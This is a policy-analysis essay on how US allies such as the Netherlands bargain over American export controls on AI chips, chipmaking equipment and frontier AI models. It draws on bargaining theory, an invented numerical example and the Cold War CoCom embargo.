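# Allied influence over a lead state's export controls and frontier AI releases

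## The decisions at issue and the powers behind them

The lead state in a technology is the state whose firms and laws control its most advanced form. In artificial intelligence (AI), that state is the United States. Its rules determine which foreign companies may buy the best AI chips and which factories may buy the machines that make chips. In June 2026 its Commerce Department also began to restrict who may use particular AI models. Allied governments, meaning those with a defence treaty or a standing security partnership with Washington, have no vote on these rules, but some control things that Washington needs. The question is whether they can change American decisions by bargaining.

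Two disputes of 2026 keep that question open. In December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026), against a bill that would extend American controls to chipmaking equipment from allied countries that do not adopt matching controls themselves. Six months earlier the Commerce Department had ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its most advanced models; Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones and switched the models off for everyone, so that allied businesses and governments lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*

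### Who decides what

An export control requires a government licence before a good, software, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. In AI, export controls can cover chips, the equipment that makes chips, model weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy of the model), or the use over a network of a model that stays on its developer's servers. The release of a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability of its time, is a separate decision about who outside the developer may use it and when.

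Congress passes the export-control statutes but has usually let the executive choose which items, buyers and destinations they cover. The MATCH Act, which Jetten opposes, would be Congress's first major attempt to write such controls into law, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Commerce officials would lose their discretion to license sales to the Chinese companies named in the bill, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

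The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls day to day, writing the regulations and deciding license applications. The White House can override the bureau. President Trump announced looser treatment for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and promised the same terms to AMD, Intel and other American firms, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The bureau followed with its own rule in January 2026.

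Release is primarily the developer's decision. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary procedure for developers and the government to work together on new frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Later that month, one developer gave its new models first to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The government had requested this, but nobody had ordered it. The developer had a reason to agree because it expected broader availability to follow within weeks.

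An ally therefore has to take its case to the part of government that controls the decision. When European trade ministers raised their objections to the MATCH Act with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, he agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. An official in Greer's position may sympathise with an ally but lack the power to grant what it wants.

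### How a licence works

The legal basis for American export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its main grant of power, printed in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President "shall control" exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, for all items under American jurisdiction. This applies to both Americans and foreigners. The Commerce Secretary exercises the power on the President's behalf. The President must also seek the cooperation of other governments so that their controls match American ones "to the extent possible", but the section does not make the President's power conditional on their agreement.

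Suppose that an American company wants to sell AI chips to a data centre abroad. It first checks whether the chips are "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They are, because they are American, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that this alone does not mean a licence is needed. The company then looks up the chips on the Commerce Control List and considers the destination, the buyer and the use. If that combination requires a licence and no exception applies, the company files an application. A typical application, as described in the National Law Review, contains technical specifications, quantities and values, the identity and ownership of the end user, and a statement of what the user will do with the goods.

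Under its own rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its first steps within nine days of registering a license application. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. *Procedures for processing license applications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a 90-day limit for a decision or a referral to the President. No foreign government has a formal role in this review.

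Officials judge each application against a review policy for that kind of item and destination, and the policy often matters more than the licence requirement. The same requirement is effectively a ban under a policy of denial but can allow sales under case-by-case review. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved certain AI chips to case-by-case review if they score below 21,000 on the bureau's measure of processing performance and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chance of getting one had changed. An ally bargaining over a control can likewise ask the lead state to change its review policy without repealing the licence requirement.

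### How the rules reach a machine built abroad

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Even if a Dutch company builds one in the Netherlands and ships it to China without it entering the United States, American rules can still apply to it in two ways.

One basis for US control is the American parts in a machine. A foreign-made product generally falls under US export regulations when controlled American components make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the few countries treated most strictly. A $100 million machine with $5 million of such parts would fall below both thresholds. But BIS has set the threshold at zero for listed chipmaking equipment bound for China, so a single controlled American chip is enough to bring a machine under the regulations.

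The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The version for chipmaking equipment can cover a listed type of machine because of a single chip in its electronics. That chip may come from a factory in Taiwan, for example, but it brings the machine under the rule if the factory depends on a tool that is itself a product of listed American technology. The maker then needs a licence if it knows the machine is going to Macau or to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, unless the regulations exclude the transaction. American tools are common in chip factories, so few modern machines are safely outside the rule.

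This is extraterritorial control, meaning control by one state over firms and goods in other countries. The ally's own law still applies, so a Dutch exporter may need permission from both governments. However, for one class of equipment used in advanced chip production, the zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the same equipment on its own control list. An ally that adopts the restriction Washington wanted therefore continues to make the licensing decisions itself.

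BIS wrote a similar rule for model weights, covering those produced abroad on controlled American chips, wherever they are sent. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, though the text remains in the regulations. Companies have less relief than some assumed, because chip exporters must still obtain licences for buyers headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a third country, according to another legal note on Mondaq.

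### Letters to single companies

Commerce can also act without a general rule by sending one company an is-informed letter. The letter tells the company that it needs a licence for named items or transactions, and breaching it is treated like breaching any other licence requirement, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) explained. For foreign-made goods under the direct product rule, BIS may give the notice orally if a signed text follows within two working days.

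The bureau has quickly broadened its use of these letters, which traditionally named particular foreign entities. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS appears to have used letters to Nvidia and AMD in April 2025 to restrict sales of chips designed for the Chinese market. In May it wrote to three suppliers of chip-design software and named China as the risk, so they could not sell to any Chinese customer without a licence. The Anthropic letter of June 2026 went further, covering foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

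Mayer Brown's lawyers found that letter unprecedented in two ways: Commerce treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it treated remote use of the model as an export. The bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. The letter's legal basis is therefore open to challenge. The more pressing problem for an ally is that a letter can take effect before its government has heard of it, whereas foreign ministers can object to a bill's published text during its months in committee.

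### Who supplies what

The American firms Nvidia and AMD lead in designing AI chips. American firms also lead in chip design software and build most of the frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski count only the United States and China as producers of such models, and estimate that the two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them.

American chip designers depend on other countries for manufacturing. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced processors they design, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The factories' equipment comes from American suppliers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA), Japanese suppliers (Tokyo Electron, Nikon) and the Dutch company ASML, which has a global monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. ASML's monopoly is the clearest example in allied territory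 of a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few parties that they can cut others off.

Allies therefore have the most leverage in hardware. With AI models, allied governments are mostly customers, and they can withhold money, data, markets or goodwill.

### What allies ask for

Most obviously, an allied government wants its companies, hospitals and cyber defenders to be able to buy the chips and use the models. Another aim is freedom to sell to third countries, which drives the Dutch position. ASML has Chinese customers, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that opposing the MATCH Act was "a matter of national interest", according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Governments may also want American developers to limit what they release, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws endangers their networks whether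 or not they use it.

These aims call for different concessions. A lead state can grant one ally access without weakening its policy much, as long as the goods are not diverted elsewhere. Freedom to sell is harder to grant, because every Dutch machine that reaches a Chinese factory weakens the control, and American competitors will ask why they must stay out. An ally that wants restraint gains almost nothing from special treatment, because the danger comes from everyone else's use of the model. A government can also have conflicting aims, such as getting its own defenders early use of a powerful model while keeping that model from the general public.

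### What counts as influence

Influence is a change from what the lead state would otherwise have done, so it cannot be measured by what the ally asked for or received. The scale below has five levels, and its last column applies them to a hypothetical American plan to ban servicing chipmaking machines in China.

| Level | What the lead state does | The imaginary servicing ban |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Acts as planned | The ban starts on the planned day |
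| Delay | Takes the same measure later | The ban starts six months late |
| Exemption | Lets a named ally escape; the restriction stays for others | Dutch firms may continue, others may not |
| Softer terms | Weakens the measure for all whom it covers | The ban covers only the newest machines |
| Reversal | Drops or withdraws the measure | Servicing goes on as before |

The levels are ranked by how much the measure itself changes, but an ally may still gain more from an exemption than from softer terms for everyone. When the ally wants restraint, the same levels apply, with a planned release as the baseline. The developer may postpone the release, narrow it or abandon it.

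It is hard to establish what a lead state would have done without allied pressure. On 2 July, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and the German group Siemens that the new requirements in its May 2025 letters on design software no longer applied (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Even if Berlin had protested in June, the timing alone would not show whether Washington had responded to Berlin, given the letters up in a bargain with Beijing, or listened to the two American firms, which also had sales to lose.

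Some concessions are also planned from the start. As introduced, the MATCH Act (U.S. Congress, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026) gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls and lets officials add up to 90 more for governments already taking verifiable steps. If the Dutch government obtained those 90 days, it would appear to have won a delay, but the drafters had already provided for that delay as a reward for compliance. Legislators may also propose harsher terms than they want so that they can concede some of them later.

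Comparisons provide better evidence of allied influence. A draft or public plan that predates the ally's protest helps establish a baseline. If one ally bargains and gets relief while another in the same position stays silent and gets none, a general change of policy in Washington is a poor explanation for the relief. Internal records are better evidence than press statements, because an allied leader gains at home from claiming a victory and an American official may prefer to present a retreat as a favour. Most such records for the disputes of 2025 and 2026 remain closed, so judgements about those disputes have to be more tentative than judgements about the Cold War.

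Observers can also underestimate an ally's influence. Officials who expect an ally to object may soften a rule before they publish it, so the ally's likely reaction shapes the result without any protest or visible concession.

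## Why a weaker ally can win concessions

A country with a small army and a modest economy can still control something that a particular American policy depends on. Scholars disagree about how much influence this gives it. Some focus on trade, others on the military alliance or on politics inside Washington, and they expect different allies to win concessions.

### Who needs whom

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a state political power when its partner needs the trade more than it does. If a supplier could find new customers within a month but its customer would need ten years to find a new supplier, a threat to stop trading frightens only the customer. Hirschman later returned to this argument in *Beyond asymmetry*, which discusses how governments can manipulate unequal economic relations. He also described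 a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build stockpiles and shifts its business to reliable partners, so that others have less power over it. According to an essay on interest.co.nz that applies both ideas to the present, the size of the American market and the American lead in technology gave President Trump leverage, and other countries are now moving trade to friendly states and trying to make more of their own semiconductors.

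Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the argument in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by separating sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if a cut-off hurts it at once, and vulnerable if the cut-off still hurts after the government has done everything it can to adapt. Bargaining power comes mostly from the other side's vulnerability. An allied bank that loses an American AI model on a Friday is sensitive, but if a comparable model from another country is running by Monday, the bank's government has little reason to make concessions to get the American one back.

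Liu and Yang (2025) formally model unequal import dependence in *International Power*, an economics working paper. In their model, countries trade with one another, but disputes can break out afterwards, and one country can then exploit another that already relies on it.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, draw on research into large networks to argue that networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. They therefore reject Keohane and Nye's expectation that dependence would run in both directions and even out as more countries became centres of exchange. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require domestic institutions that can give the hub orders.

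Farrell and Newman argue that an ally's influence depends on which states have jurisdiction over a network's hub. They found that to gather information from the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers, or to cut other states out of it, the United States needed its allies' jurisdiction as well as its own, and could do both only "so long as they agree". For internet communications, Washington could gather information without allied consent but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out. That last point is dated, since the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cut off foreign users. Their argument implies that allies will have little influence over the leading models as long as those models run under American law alone.

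The disagreement matters to any ally deciding whether to build a substitute for an American technology. If Keohane and Nye were right, others will fill the gaps in the network in time and the investment should succeed, but Farrell and Newman describe the imbalances as enduring. Under either theory, American dependence on an ally doesn't automatically give the ally's government influence, because the valuable asset usually belongs to a company that wants to keep selling. The government must be able to interrupt those sales, and Washington must believe that it would.

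### What the alliance adds

Allies also rely on one another in war, which changes what each can safely refuse. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes the fear of abandonment, in which a partner fails to help when needed, and the fear of entrapment, in which a partner drags a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share. Guarding against one tends to increase the other. In technology policy, a government that joins every American restriction on China protects its standing in Washington but exposes its own companies to Chinese retaliation.

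Snyder compared the years 1904 to 1914, when several great powers could change partners, with the NATO of his own time, when two superpowers each led a bloc. He found the dilemma weaker in the two-bloc world and considered this a major reason why quarrels within NATO persisted. An ally risks less by arguing if it is confident that its protector will stay. A dependable American guarantee should therefore make allies bolder in disputes over export controls, while a president who casts doubt on it should make them more cautious, at least until they can defend themselves.

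Snyder's *Alliance politics* later studied influence between allies directly, through 22 episodes of bargaining inside alliances between 1879 and 1914. The cases involved Germany, Austria, Russia and France. All four were great powers, much closer to one another in strength than the Netherlands or South Korea is to the United States, so the findings may not carry over fully.

Keohane examined the more lopsided case in *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), an article about the tactics minor partners use to influence American policy. James updated it fifty years later in *Influencing the United States* and sorted the tactics into bargaining, lobbying and bonding. An ally bargains by offering or withholding something. It can lobby American officials directly, or work through intermediaries and its diaspora in the United States. Bonding means building close political and institutional ties.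 Under Hirschman's theory, an ally with nothing to withhold has little hope of winning concessions, but in Keohane's and James's accounts it can still use lobbying and bonding, which don't require a chokepoint. The tactics can conflict, however, because a government that has spent years proving its loyalty will find it awkward to issue a threat.

Asking for better terms may damage the alliance. Leppo's dissertation on alliance politics found that feelings of commitment to an alliance weaken when the weaker partner tries to renegotiate it. A survey of South Korean citizens in the same work found that an unreliable partner reduces trust in the agreement and makes people want less military integration, so heavy-handed treatment by the lead state can damage the alliance too. Both results concern attitudes to military commitments, so a quarrel over chip licences may do less harm.

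### Bargaining at home and abroad

The theories so far treat each government as if it had one will. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, instead described a leader as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who must accept any deal.

Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted on its own. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder over oil imports. Putnam concluded that the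 governments would very probably not have made these changes without foreign pressure, and that the pressure would have failed without supporters at home.

The central concept in his account is the win-set, the set of agreements that a government's constituents would accept if the only alternative were no agreement. Two governments can strike a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a small win-set can demand better terms, because he can plausibly claim that his legislature would reject anything less. Carter used this argument with Panama's leader in the canal negotiations when he warned that further American concessions would endanger ratification in the Senate. When Jamieson Greer told European trade ministers that the MATCH Act came from Congress, his answer had the same effect, whether or not he meant it as a tactic.

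Disagreement in Washington can help or hurt an ally, depending on what the dispute is about. If everyone there wants the toughest possible control and disagrees only about how much friction with allies to risk, the hardliners give American negotiators a reason to refuse concessions. The ally's chances improve if some Americans want what it wants. For example, an American equipment maker that opposes a sales ban for its own reasons becomes what Putnam calls a silent ally at the other side's domestic table.

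Putnam illustrated the second possibility with a vote. Suppose 45 per cent of constituents would accept only deal A, another 45 per cent would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10 per cent would accept either. Each deal would pass with 55 per cent. If 90 per cent would accept only A, B would fail. Division among its constituents therefore lets a government sign either deal instead of only A.

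An ally can also direct its offers at politicians whose votes are undecided. In Putnam's analysis, a concession is worth as much as it adds to the chance of ratification, whatever its value to the country as a whole. A new factory in an undecided senator's state could do more for an ally than a larger investment in the state of a senator who already supports the agreement. This requires good information, though, and the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Putnam also noted that the separation of powers makes foreign governments warier of dealing with the United States, because Congress may not deliver what a president agrees to.

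Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's theory. One weak point is the basic model's assumption, which Putnam made as a simplification, that negotiators have no policy preferences of their own and simply want a deal their constituents will accept. This assumption fits poorly when a president cares about an export control for its own sake or gains at home by defying foreigners.

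Risse-Kappen (1995) argued in *Cooperation among Democracies* that Canada and the West European allies influenced American foreign policy during the Cold War more than most analysts assume, and that theories of power-based bargaining could not explain this influence. His cases included the Korean War, the test-ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 and the Cuban missile crisis, all from a period when American supremacy within the alliance was undisputed. He traced the influence to norms of timely consultation, the use of domestic pressures in dealings between allies, and coalitions that crossed national borders.

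The last two of these fit Putnam's account well. The consultation norm is a separate claim, that an ally can change a decision without threatening anything because American officials feel obliged to hear it before they decide. The claim also predicts consequences for breaking the norm, and Risse-Kappen treated the Suez crisis of 1956 as such a violation. On this approach, an ally will have more influence over a decision that passes through regular consultations than over a letter that officials send to one company without warning. The evidence comes mostly from decisions about war and nuclear weapons, in which Europe's own survival was at stake, and American officials may feel less obliged to consult about a commercial licence.

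### How much the lead state needs company

Consultation gives an ally a hearing, but the ally can win concessions in return for its cooperation only if the lead state gains something from it. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, studied how states assemble coalitions to impose economic sanctions. She found that the coalition itself often results from coercion, with one strongly interested state using persuasion, threats and promises to bring in the others. She tested her argument on 99 cases since 1945 and four detailed case studies, including the American-led embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. She concluded that credible commitments win cooperation, and that it helps if international institutions take part and the leading state is willing to bear heavy costs itself.

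An ally that stops sales to China at American request may fear that Washington will later relent and let American firms take its customers. If American firms also give up sales, the ally has better reason to believe that the policy will last. It can therefore ask for equal sacrifice. Allies had grounds to do so in 2026, because Washington had loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips in January while Congress was considering tighter controls on machines made in allied countries.

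Drezner (2000) questioned whether coalitions help sanctions succeed. Repeated statistical tests had found either no link between international cooperation and success or a negative one, and at least four studies concluded that the successful cases involved the least cooperation. If the lead state does as well alone, an ally's offer to join is worth little. But governments may seek partners mainly when the target is stubborn, in which case coalitions would fail more often without causing the failure. Sanctions also usually aim to change a government's policy by hurting it, whereas an export control on a scarce machine aims to deprive the buyer of it. A single foreign supplier outside the control can defeat that aim, so Drezner's finding weakens the ally's position less for export controls than for sanctions generally.

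### A bargaining example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lead state wants to keep a type of machine from a rival, and an ally's firms also make the machine. The control is worth 100 to the lead state with the ally's help and 40 without it. Helping costs the ally 30 in lost sales. The lead state can compensate the ally with money, access to another technology, or any other concession the ally values.

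Suppose first that the lead state cannot force the ally to take part. If the talks fail, the lead state gets 40 and the ally gets 0, because the ally goes on selling as before. These payoffs are the two sides' outside options. An agreement produces 100 − 30 = 70 in total, compared with 40 without one, so the gain is 30. If the two governments split the gain equally, each gets 15 more than its outside option. The lead state therefore ends up with 40 + 15 = 55, so it pays the ally 100 − 55 = 45. After losing 30 in sales, the ally is 15 ahead.

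The outcome changes if the lead state can impose the control extraterritorially. Enforcement is costly and some machines evade the control, so the lead state gets 55 without an agreement. The ally loses its sales and also suffers penalties and disruption, which brings it to −45. The no-deal total is now 10, and an agreement still produces 70, a gain of 60. Each side gets half the gain, so the lead state ends with 55 + 30 = 85 and pays the ally only 15. The ally ends with 15 − 30 = −15. It would have been better off if the lead state had never acted, but it signs because refusing would leave it at −45.

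Finally, suppose there is an even chance that the ally will carry out its threat, and both sides know it. The expected no-deal payoffs are then halfway between the earlier ones, at 47.5 for the lead state and −22.5 for the ally, or 25 in total. The agreement adds 45, and each side gets 22.5 of that. The lead state ends with 70 and pays the ally 30, which exactly covers the ally's lost sales.

| Chance that the lead state imposes the control | No-deal payoffs (lead state, ally) | Gain from a deal | Payment | Final payoffs (lead state, ally) |
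|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 0 | 30 | 45 | 55, 15 |
| Even | 47.5, −22.5 | 45 | 30 | 70, 0 |
| Certain | 55, −45 | 60 | 15 | 85, −15 |

The ally offers the same help in every row, and only its belief in the threat changes. With these numbers, each ten-point fall in the chance of imposition raises the payment by 3. An ally can therefore get better terms without offering anything new, for instance if a court challenge or opposition from American firms makes the threat less likely to succeed. Likewise, the lead state benefits from a credible threat even if it never carries it out.

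The threat is credible here because imposing the control leaves the lead state with 55, more than the 40 it gets by leaving the ally alone. If the ally could retaliate with 20 worth of damage, imposing the control would leave the lead state with only 35. The lead state would then lose by carrying out its threat, and an ally that understood this could hold out for 45 again. The lead state might still accept the loss to show other allies that it means what it says.

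The numbers also illustrate Putnam's point about small win-sets. Without the threat, the lead state would pay at most 60 for the ally's help, and the ally would accept anything above 30. If the ally's parliament refuses to approve less than 40, the possible payments run from 40 to 60, and their midpoint rises from 45 to 50. If the parliament insists on 65, there is no deal and neither government gains. Using the midpoint assumes an equal split, but a government that needs an agreement before an election will probably settle for less than half.

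### Six conditions to test

The theories and the example yield six conditions under which an ally should have more influence. An observer can test them against cases by judging each one from what the governments could have known before the decision. Otherwise it is too easy to infer from a concession that the ally must have been strong.

1. The ally holds something that the policy needs. In the example this is the difference between 100 and 40. Allies that control an essential input should obtain more than allies that are only customers, and the condition fails if they do not.

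2. The lead state's threat is doubtful. An ally should do better when its firms can escape American jurisdiction, or when acting without the ally would visibly hurt American interests. If allies concede equally to strong and weak threats, credibility matters less than the example suggests.

3. The lead state is divided at home. The division has to include Americans who want what the ally wants. Disagreement over how hard to push the ally does not count.

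4. Allies act together. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018), a survey of research, reports that small states prefer multilateral organisations because these reduce the inequality of power, make diplomacy cheaper and constrain large states. Unity should matter most when one ally can replace another, as when several governments offer money or markets and Washington can choose among them. If a control needs every supplier to take part, a single ally can hold out for better terms by itself.

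5. The ally is consulted before the decision. Risse-Kappen's argument implies that early access should change outcomes even without a threat. A consultation that merely informs an ally of a settled plan does not satisfy the condition.

6. The ally has a workable alternative. In the version of the example without a threat, raising the ally's no-deal payoff from 0 to 10 raises the payment from 45 to 50. The alternative has to be usable during the dispute. A national AI model due in five years does little for a government whose access ends this week.

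The conditions can overlap. A chokepoint gives the ally something to offer and also lets it retaliate, which weakens the lead state's threat. A concession in such a case would support both conditions without showing which one produced it.

### The realist objection

Realists, who explain the behaviour of states by power and the need for security, would expect the six conditions to matter little. They would argue that a government that relies on American forces for its defence will not risk that protection for the sake of chip sales or access to a model. American officials need not mention troops, because the ally's ministers will think of them anyway. On this view, security dependence outweighs all six conditions, and an ally wins only what Washington can give up easily or already wanted to do.

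The same invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. In the version where the lead state cannot impose its control abroad, if refusing to help would put at risk protection worth 90 to the ally, the no-deal payoffs become 40 for the lead state and −90 for the ally. An equal split of the gain now leaves the lead state with 100 and the ally with −30, so the lead state gives nothing in return for the ally's help, even though the ally still holds the machine.

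The argument works only if the ally believes it could lose American protection over a technology dispute. But the United States has its own interests in defending its allies, and withdrawing troops over an export licence would damage those interests. Snyder explains the quarrels within NATO by a similar confidence that the alliance will survive them. Risse-Kappen's cases also count against the realists, since the Europeans of the 1950s depended heavily on American protection and, on his evidence, still influenced American decisions. A realist can answer that the United States listened because it had its own interest in avoiding a wider war.

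Comparing cases can help decide between the two views. If the realists are right, the allies most exposed to attack should concede the most, whatever technology they control, and changing any of the six conditions should make little difference. The opposing view predicts that an ally whose need for protection stays the same will do better when it holds a stronger position on the issue in dispute. The 1982 quarrel over the Soviet gas pipeline is an early test, because European governments that relied on American troops openly defied American export rules.

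## Withholding cooperation: the Cold War trade embargo

The European governments that defied American export rules in 1982 had enforced the Cold War trade embargo for three decades, though no treaty obliged them to. Washington needed their help, so they sometimes bargained by threatening to withdraw it.

### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris to agree which goods its members would keep from Communist countries. The United States, Britain and France began the discussions in private, and the founding governments settled the framework in November 1949. CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953, and CoCom had 17 members when it closed on 31 March 1994. According to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the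 founders probably never put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to take part or follow CoCom's decisions. West German officials told the office that CoCom had to stay informal, because ratifying a treaty would have forced parliaments to debate the embargo in public.

CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military potential, such as computers and jet engines. CoCom banned the sale of some of these, allowed others in fixed quantities, and allowed the rest as long as the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

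Each government wrote CoCom's lists into its own law and punished its own firms for violations. CoCom had no inspectors and could not fine anyone. In the early 1980s the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* described self-reporting as perhaps the greatest limit on the system. Exporters had to tell their governments about a sale, and the governments then had to submit it to CoCom in Paris.

A firm that wanted to sell a banned item could ask for an exception. Its government took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting, where every other member had to agree. Most requests succeeded. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that members considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected 31, and that the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. A government could still overrule CoCom by declaring that its national interest required the sale, but a State Department official told the office that governments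 had done this only about 12 times in 30 years.

### What unanimity gave each side

Suppose the United States wanted to ban sales of a machine tool that West German firms also made. It would propose the tool for CoCom's industrial list, but additions required a unanimous decision. If West Germany refused, the tool stayed off the list, and West German firms could sell it to the Soviet Union without asking for an exception. The United States could forbid its own firms to sell, but the Soviet Union would get the tool from West Germany, and the American firms would lose the order. To get any joint control, American negotiators had to narrow their proposal until West Germany accepted it.

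In one annual review of about 120 controlled items, CoCom members added five that the Americans had proposed but could not agree on five others in electronics, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The 1984 press report *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* described negotiations over some 100 American requests for new listings. A Senate aide who had visited CoCom complained of endless haggling over the meaning of words. William Root, who had resigned from the State Department partly over its export-control strategy, blamed the American side, arguing that Washington opened with demands it expected to drop and that allies had stopped taking its demands seriously.

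The unanimity rule worked against the allies, however, when they wanted to remove an item from the list. The United States alone could keep the item there and could also block an exception for it. The rule therefore favored keeping the list as it was. An ally that wanted a shorter list had to persuade Washington or threaten to act outside CoCom, which would have been lawful because the ally had signed no agreement.

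Washington could also act alone, and it kept a longer control list for American firms than CoCom's. According to the National Academies, American law already reached goods abroad that came from the United States or contained American products or technology, as well as any exporter that Americans owned or controlled. Foreign companies could wait a long time for Washington's permission to resell American goods. CoCom's rules allowed 18 days for a decision on an exception, with extensions, and the United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. Some Europeans suspected it of delaying competitors on purpose, though by 1979 more of them blamed American bureaucracy.

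In the early years, Washington could also use aid to put pressure on its allies. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. Washington never cut off aid under the act. Presidents could waive the penalty, and American officials approved exceptions in CoCom partly to avoid having to punish an ally.

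### The shorter lists and the end of the China differential

Two scholars estimate from national lists and interviews that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Governments created a separate China Committee, ChinCom, whose controls on China and North Korea were stricter than those on the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential".

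Britain was the first to press for a shorter main list. On 25 February 1954 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that "a substantial relaxation" of the rules would be beneficial (The Spectator, 1954). His government then sent proposals to Washington, which President Eisenhower called "not safe" in a cable, according to TIME. Churchill agreed to talks and asked for them to begin as soon as possible (State Department, 1954). Harold Stassen, who ran the American aid programme, flew over to negotiate with the British and French. He later credited Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, with making a satisfactory result possible, according to published State Department minutes. Between March and August the list fell from 265 items to 170.

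British pressure probably made the cut deeper than Washington had planned, but there would have been some revision without it. The fighting in Korea had stopped in July 1953, and Washington had adopted a new policy on trade controls that November, three months before Churchill's speech. The 1954 review put the multilateral part of that policy into effect, according to a State Department memorandum (Kalijarvi, 1957). In his cable, Eisenhower objected to how far Britain wanted to go.

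The China controls looked stranger once the Soviet list was shorter, because a British firm could now sell goods to Moscow that it could not sell to Beijing. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* records that in November 1955 Dulles, the American secretary of state, asked Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, to take no action while the United States was negotiating with China in Geneva. In December Britain proposed to take items off the China list on its own. Dulles replied in a personal message, sent as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that this would bring down "the entire cooperative structure" and cause ill feeling between the two countries, but he offered to discuss some liberalisation. Macmillan agreed to wait until he and Eden had visited Washington.

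Britain's retreat made its threat less believable. The CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations* called even Britain's minimum proposal sweeping and doubted that Britain would go ahead alone. But allies were already weakening the China controls through exceptions for banned goods. The exceptions they proposed rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. By March 1957 Kalijarvi was warning that the issue could divide the United States from Britain and France, and recommended a compromise.

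*U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* reported in April that Washington had offered a compromise: it would relax some controls on China if its allies tightened controls on the Soviet bloc. Britain had already rejected the idea. In *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)*, its ambassador in Washington reminded the Americans that simply moving items from the China list to the Soviet list would not win general acceptance. He added that more than 100 members of Parliament from both sides of the House had signed a motion against the embargo. This is an example of Putnam's small win-set, because the ambassador cited opposition in his own legislature to explain why his government could not give way.

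Talks in Paris failed in mid-May. On 22 May a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that Britain would have to reconsider its whole position if the Americans did not agree, according to *Trade With China*. Eight days later the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Britain still banned exports to China of goods on the Soviet embargo list. Lloyd expected most other members to follow Britain, and the differential between the Chinese and Soviet lists disappeared that year.

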